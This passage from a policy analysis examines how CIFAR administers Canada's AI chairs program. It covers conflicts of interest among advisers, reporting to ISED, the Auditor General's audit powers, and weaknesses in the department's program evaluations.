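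Toope's answer is reasonable on jobs, since foreign laboratories gave some of Canada's AI graduates a reason to stay. It is less convincing on who profits from the research, since a scientist can work in Montreal while a foreign company owns the resulting products or patents. The exchange also did not cover whether company employees should help decide who receives public money.

The same overlap has existed among the federal government's AI advisers. An earlier CIFAR list of its affiliates on the Advisory Council included Hinton and Sutton, with their posts at Google and DeepMind. The companies therefore had employees on both the council and the committee that assessed the chairs.

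Rawji also chairs the board of The Logic, the business news outlet that published Hemmadi's articles. The Logic disclosed this at the end of the interview with Toope. Hemmadi's questions in that interview were fairly tough, and there is no sign that the connection softened his reporting. The connection still matters because The Logic has covered the Strategy more closely than most news outlets.

### Independence from the researchers CIFAR funds

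Research funders usually ask other researchers to judge applications, because officials rarely know enough to tell a promising idea from a weak one. This is especially true in AI, where the research changes quickly. Peer review also protects science from politics, since a minister who chose the chairs might favour a region or a fashionable topic.

CIFAR's history complicates this argument. A typical panel might well have turned down Hinton's unfashionable proposal in 2004. By 2018 his approach was dominant, and three of the eight people on the new advisory committee came from the program he had founded. They were well qualified to assess work on neural networks but may have been less open to researchers who thought the field had taken a wrong turn. The 2026 award recipients include a biologist and a cognitive scientist, which suggests that the program has become broader.

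Personal connections are also hard to avoid, because the field is so small that almost anyone qualified to judge the nominees will know some of them or their supervisors. LeCun, for example, helped assess nominations from institutes where his long-time colleagues Hinton and Bengio held top scientific roles.

At least four of the researchers CIFAR funds as chairs also sat on the Strategy's National Program Committee in July 2026: Angel Chang, Alona Fyshe and Marlos Machado, all at Amii, and Guillaume Lajoie at Mila. CIFAR's list of chairs does not describe the committee's powers. Their membership is sensible and carries little risk if the committee mostly plans meetings and training, but if it helps decide how to divide grants, they could be advising on money for themselves or their colleagues.

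The AI safety program relies even more on people from inside the Strategy. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) listed 11 members of the CAISI Research Council. Five were Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, including both program directors, and three were staff of the institutes. The other three were an official from the National Research Council (the federal government's research organization), Strome, and Mathias Lécuyer, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who has since become a chair.

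This council advises CIFAR on how to deliver the program, and its members include some of the country's leading researchers on AI safety. Chairs can also work on projects the program funds. For example, Wenhu Chen, a chair at the University of Waterloo, is on a program team that studies how AI systems treat different dialects. Because the council is made up largely of chairs and institute staff, its members may be advising on their colleagues' work. More members from abroad would make this less likely, but they would know less about Canadian researchers and the government's needs.

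Committees usually handle conflicts of interest by having members declare them and leave the room when a colleague's application comes up. This works reasonably well for individual awards, but not when the committee discusses whether the program should grow, because most members would benefit.

CIFAR shares that interest with the institutes. It has to judge the researchers they nominate and hold the institutes to their funding agreements, but it also joined them in the 2025 request for $434 million. CIFAR and the institutes were poorly placed to judge impartially whether Canada needed to spend more, though they may well have been right that it did.

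## How CIFAR answers for public money

An organization is accountable when it has to answer to someone for specific things and faces consequences if it answers poorly. CIFAR answers mainly to ISED, which funds it, and only indirectly to Parliament and the public. It has to account for its spending and for a list of results, mostly counts of people, partnerships and publications. The government could even move the program elsewhere, but there is no sign it has ever penalized CIFAR.

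### Reports, payments and accounts

The money for the chairs passes through several contracts. Under these contracts, the institutes report to CIFAR and CIFAR reports to ISED, whose minister answers to Parliament.

According to ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan*, CIFAR must submit quarterly financial reports and annual reports on its finances and performance. Officials meet CIFAR regularly to discuss progress and problems. CIFAR's second-phase agreement also requires operating plans, according to ISED's *Management Response and Action Plan* (2022), the department's reply to its first evaluation. ISED staff use spending claims and risk assessments to manage the Strategy's agreements.

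ISED judges CIFAR's work on the Strategy by seven main indicators. Six are counts of chairs, research teams, partnerships, publications, events and graduates. The seventh is Canada's place in a Stanford University ranking of countries' strength in AI, which depends on investment and business activity that CIFAR does not control. None of the seven shows whether CIFAR picked the right researchers or whether they stayed in Canada after their awards ended.

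ISED calls its payments to CIFAR "non-repayable", which means CIFAR does not have to return money it has spent within the rules. Federal contribution agreements normally let a department hold back payments and recover money spent outside the rules. In 2006 a government lawyer told a parliamentary committee that most funding agreements also gave the government a right to audit the recipient, according to openparliament.ca. The Departmental Plan does not set out these terms for CIFAR, and neither of ISED's evaluations mentions an audit of CIFAR or a recovery of funds.

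Parliament has more control over the money than it did in 2017. That year's budget law authorized the first-phase payments in advance, but Parliament has to approve the second-phase money annually. The total for a single year is still hard to determine. For 2024–25, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Section 18*, part of the federal government's annual accounts, lists $22.7 million available for CIFAR's work on the Strategy. ISED forecast $28.5 million, and CIFAR's statements show $29.7 million in revenue.

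Most of the gap between the two federal figures is probably funding from 2017. ISED says that funding ends in March 2026, four years later than first planned. The government's accounts would list it separately from money that Parliament approves each year.

CIFAR also publishes annual financial statements. As a registered charity, it must file a yearly return with the Canada Revenue Agency, which posts the returns online and can cancel the registration of a charity that doesn't file. The statements and returns show CIFAR's income and spending but contain little information about what the Strategy achieved.

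### What the public and the Auditor General can examine

The Access to Information Act lets people request records from about 250 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Info Source*. CIFAR is probably not one of them. The Act applies to departments, Crown corporations and other bodies named in its schedules, and a private charity does not come under it just by accepting federal money.

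The Canada Foundation for Innovation, an independent non-profit that pays for research equipment with ISED's money, is on the list. Parliament could therefore extend the law to CIFAR without making it part of the government.

For now, members of the public can ask ISED for its records about CIFAR, such as the contribution agreement and annual reports, although the department may withhold confidential information. They probably can't get records that only CIFAR holds, which may include the committee's assessments of nominees and how many it turned down.

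The Auditor General, who examines federal spending for Parliament, has stronger powers. Section 7.1 of the Government of Canada's *Auditor General Act* (2006) applies to a "recipient under any funding agreement". It lets the Auditor General examine whether a recipient broke its agreement, used the money without regard to economy and efficiency, kept poor accounts, or lacked a satisfactory way of measuring and reporting its results.

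The Act takes its definition of a recipient from the Financial Administration Act. CIFAR almost certainly qualifies, since it has received tens of millions of dollars under written agreements with ISED and is not a government body.

The Auditor General can examine how CIFAR uses federal money, but not everything CIFAR does. In 2006, a Justice Department lawyer said the Auditor General could examine how a recipient had used funds "within that funding agreement", according to openparliament.ca (2006). Andrew Hayes, the deputy auditor general, later told MPs that when the office examines a funded foundation, "the funding agreement becomes the centrepiece of our mandate", according to testimony on openparliament.ca. The Auditor General can also audit ISED's supervision of CIFAR. The office decides when to act, and there is no sign that it has examined CIFAR's work on the Strategy.

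ISED also funded Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a non-profit foundation that chose clean-technology projects and supported them with federal money. In June 2024 the Auditor General reported that the foundation had paid for ineligible projects and failed to follow its conflict-of-interest policies. The government announced that it would move the foundation's programs to the National Research Council, a decision it made before ISED had finished its own evaluation of the foundation. ISED planned to pay for closing the foundation in 2025–26.

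Nobody has published similar findings about CIFAR. But several of its advisers have overlapping roles, and ISED's regular evaluations do not check how CIFAR handles conflicts of interest in individual awards.

CIFAR can also lose money for reasons unrelated to its performance. Its core funding is moving to ISED's Strategic Science Fund, which supports several research organizations. Osman (2026) reports in *ISED cuts size of Strategic Science Fund after signing agreements with recipients* that ISED cut $20 million from the $800 million fund after recipients had signed their agreements. The cut was part of government-wide savings. It is unclear whether CIFAR lost any funding.

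### What ISED's evaluators found

The Financial Administration Act requires ISED to evaluate its larger funding programs every five years. ISED's 2022 evaluation covered CIFAR's core programs and the Strategy from April 2016 to March 2021. The evaluators held 31 interviews, carried out five case studies and received 219 survey responses, a response rate of 30%. They found CIFAR's funding model efficient, and interviewees said ISED's oversight was appropriate.

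ISED's second-phase evaluation covered the whole Strategy, except its work on standards, from November 2020 to March 2025. The evaluators held 38 interviews and received survey responses from 72 of 120 chairs.

The evaluation's cover date, January 2025, is almost certainly wrong, because it falls before the end of the period the evaluation covers. In June 2025, ISED (2025) still listed the evaluation as unfinished in its five-year evaluation plan. ISED's web index lists it under 2025–26, so January 2026 is more likely. ISED normally responds to an evaluation with an action plan. The index doesn't list one for this evaluation, but one may still exist, since the index also omits the department's response to the 2022 evaluation.

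The second-phase evaluators found that CIFAR and the institutes were ahead of most of their targets.

| Indicator | Earliest figure given | 2023–24 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 113 (2021–22) | 129 | 135 by March 2026 |
| Graduates supervised by chairs | 254 (2022–23) | 310 | 160 by March 2026 |
| Research teams at the institutes | 175 (2021–22) | 360 | 150 |
| Active partnerships | 314 (2021–22) | 357 | 250 by March 2026 |

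Only the target for chairs was above the earliest figure. ISED can learn little about CIFAR's performance from the other targets, because CIFAR and the institutes could have met them even if their results had declined. Some first-phase targets were just as easy. CIFAR and the institutes had 52 partnerships in 2017–18, but their target for March 2020 was 46. The chairs took part in 118 international policy consultations over four years, against a target of five.

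Canada did less well in international comparisons. It fell to third place in the Stanford ranking, one place below its target. The second-phase evaluators also cite the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which found that Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022. Canada still had more AI researchers than before, but other countries were adding them faster. CIFAR is hardly to blame for that, but meeting its targets did not keep Canada near the top.

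The surveys are more useful for judging what the funding changed. Of the chairs who replied to the second-phase survey, 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered, and 61% had considered a job abroad. But those who considered leaving might have stayed anyway, and grant recipients have reasons to say that their funding matters.

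### Problems with data, costs and supervision

Much of the evidence on performance starts as figures researchers report about themselves. In 2022 the evaluators found unusually high values in these figures, work from outside the reporting year, and papers counted more than once because several co-authors had reported them. Members of CIFAR's core programs reported 11,741 major publications over five years, while a search of an outside database found 1,802 over a similar period. The figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one includes working papers and covers more people, but the gap shows why the evaluators wanted the self-reported numbers checked.

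The problems were in the core programs' publication counts, so they do not prove that the Strategy's figures were wrong, but both sets of figures belonged to the same performance measurement system. The evaluation also contains mistakes about the Strategy. Its table of publications by AI researchers gives the Vector Institute 332 papers in 2017–18, which is also the total given for all three institutes. The institutes' figures for 2019–20 do not add up to the total either.

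ISED accepted the evaluators' recommendation on data quality and promised a new measurement plan by December 2022, with a review of how CIFAR collected its data and possible checks against outside databases. It also promised targets for including underrepresented groups, such as women, among the chairs. The second-phase evaluators had no figures on these groups for the first two years, but in 2023–24 they reported that 61% of chairs belonged to at least one. The evaluators do not say whether the checks on publications improved.

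The evidence on administrative costs is also weak. The 2022 evaluators calculated that CIFAR spent 11.8% on administration, down from an average of 14% in the previous evaluation and generally less than similar organizations. But their calculation excluded the Strategy. They also noted that comparing CIFAR with the other organizations was difficult because some of them run their own research sites and CIFAR does not.

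For the first phase of the Strategy, the closest figure for administrative costs is the 7% that CIFAR kept, which excludes whatever the institutes spent on administering the chairs. In the second-phase evaluation, ISED published operating costs for the institutes and the industry clusters but not for CIFAR.

The evaluators were more critical of how ISED and the funded organizations managed their agreements in the second phase. The organizations had mostly met their reporting duties, but some performance indicators and financial reports were missing. The evaluators found most of the missing information elsewhere and do not say whether CIFAR was responsible for any gaps. They report that CIFAR's funding timeline needed several amendments and that some of its money moved from one year to the next. This may be because it is hard to predict when a professor will accept a job, rather than because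 of poor management.

Interviewees said that high turnover among ISED's operational staff made the agreements harder to manage. When officials change often, CIFAR may know much more about its agreement than the people overseeing it.

### How much the evaluations can show

ISED's Audit and Evaluation Branch produced both evaluations. The branch's head reports to the deputy minister, the department's top official, who also approves the evaluations. The department is therefore reviewing a program it designed, paid for and supervised. Outside assessors review the branch's work every five years, most recently in March 2024, but they look at how it carries out evaluations in general.

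The choice of interviewees is a larger problem. Of the 38 people interviewed for the second-phase evaluation, 14 were executives or board members of funded organizations, 15 were chairs or members of the International Scientific Advisory Committee, three sat on the Strategy's National Program Committee, and six were ISED managers. The evaluators interviewed nobody clearly independent of the program. A researcher whose nomination had failed, or one at a university with no link to the institutes, might have described the program differently.

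The 2022 evaluators interviewed a somewhat wider group, including people from universities and other parts of government. To reduce the bias they had warned about, they promised confidentiality and compared answers across groups and with other evidence. The second-phase evaluators also compared several kinds of evidence but did not list biased answers as a limitation.

Some of the outside evidence was also connected to CIFAR. The 2022 evaluators cited a 2020 study of the Strategy's impact that CIFAR had commissioned from Accenture, a consulting firm. They used it to show that between 2015 and 2019 Canada had risen 20 places to fourth in a ranking of countries by how many LinkedIn users with AI skills moved there. The data were not CIFAR's own, but CIFAR did not name its first chairs until 2018, so much of the rise may have had other causes, such as the arrival of company laboratories.

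Neither evaluation had a comparison group for the chairs, such as similar researchers who did not receive the award or AI researchers funded by the granting councils. This makes it hard to separate the effect of CIFAR's money from the effects of other grants and a worldwide boom in AI.

The evaluations are still useful. The second-phase evaluators published several findings unfavorable to the department, including Canada's falling rankings and long delays in a computing project. Their evidence is good enough to show that CIFAR ran the program, filled most of the planned positions and satisfied the people it funded. It is much weaker on whether CIFAR chose the best researchers or whether another organization would have done better.

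### An outside body or direct departmental control

Supporters of outside delivery say a small organization can act quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CIFAR started a grant program for AI research on treatments and public health. Recipients of its AI Catalyst grants told the second-phase evaluators that CIFAR approved applications quickly and required little paperwork.

But outside bodies can also be slow. ISED paid the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, another non-profit, to expand computing capacity for AI researchers, and most parts of the project ran one to two years late. The evaluators blamed procurement, limited supplies of equipment and the number of organizations involved. Buying computers is harder than awarding small grants, so CIFAR's speed may owe as much to its simpler task as to its independence.

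Flexible funding is a similar case because the flexibility comes from the terms of the awards, which ISED or a granting council could also offer. In the second-phase survey, 85% of chairs named the freedom to recruit researchers and students as a benefit of the program. Interviewees said that stable five-year awards let them move quickly into new subjects such as AI safety.

The need for scientific judgement is the best reason to keep the choice of chairs outside the department. Officials would need outside experts to assess the nominees anyway, and high staff turnover would make it hard for ISED to build its own expertise. But the granting councils, which are public bodies subject to the access law, also use expert reviewers. The need for expertise is therefore a stronger reason to keep the decision away from department officials than to give it to CIFAR.

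The case for more direct control rests mainly on the Strategy's weak coordination and on cost. Interviewees said that using several organizations allowed each to specialize but caused some duplication and required more money for management and oversight. ISED already pays the three institutes directly for their work with businesses, and all three spent the money on the agreed schedule and kept their operating costs within the 15% limit. ISED can evidently manage agreements with the institutes without CIFAR, although these agreements do not require ISED to decide which scientists to fund.

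On this evidence, ISED has more reason to take over coordination than the chairs. It could also require CIFAR to publish how many nominations it receives and rejects, and how much it spends running the Strategy. Neither change would give officials a say in who becomes a chair.
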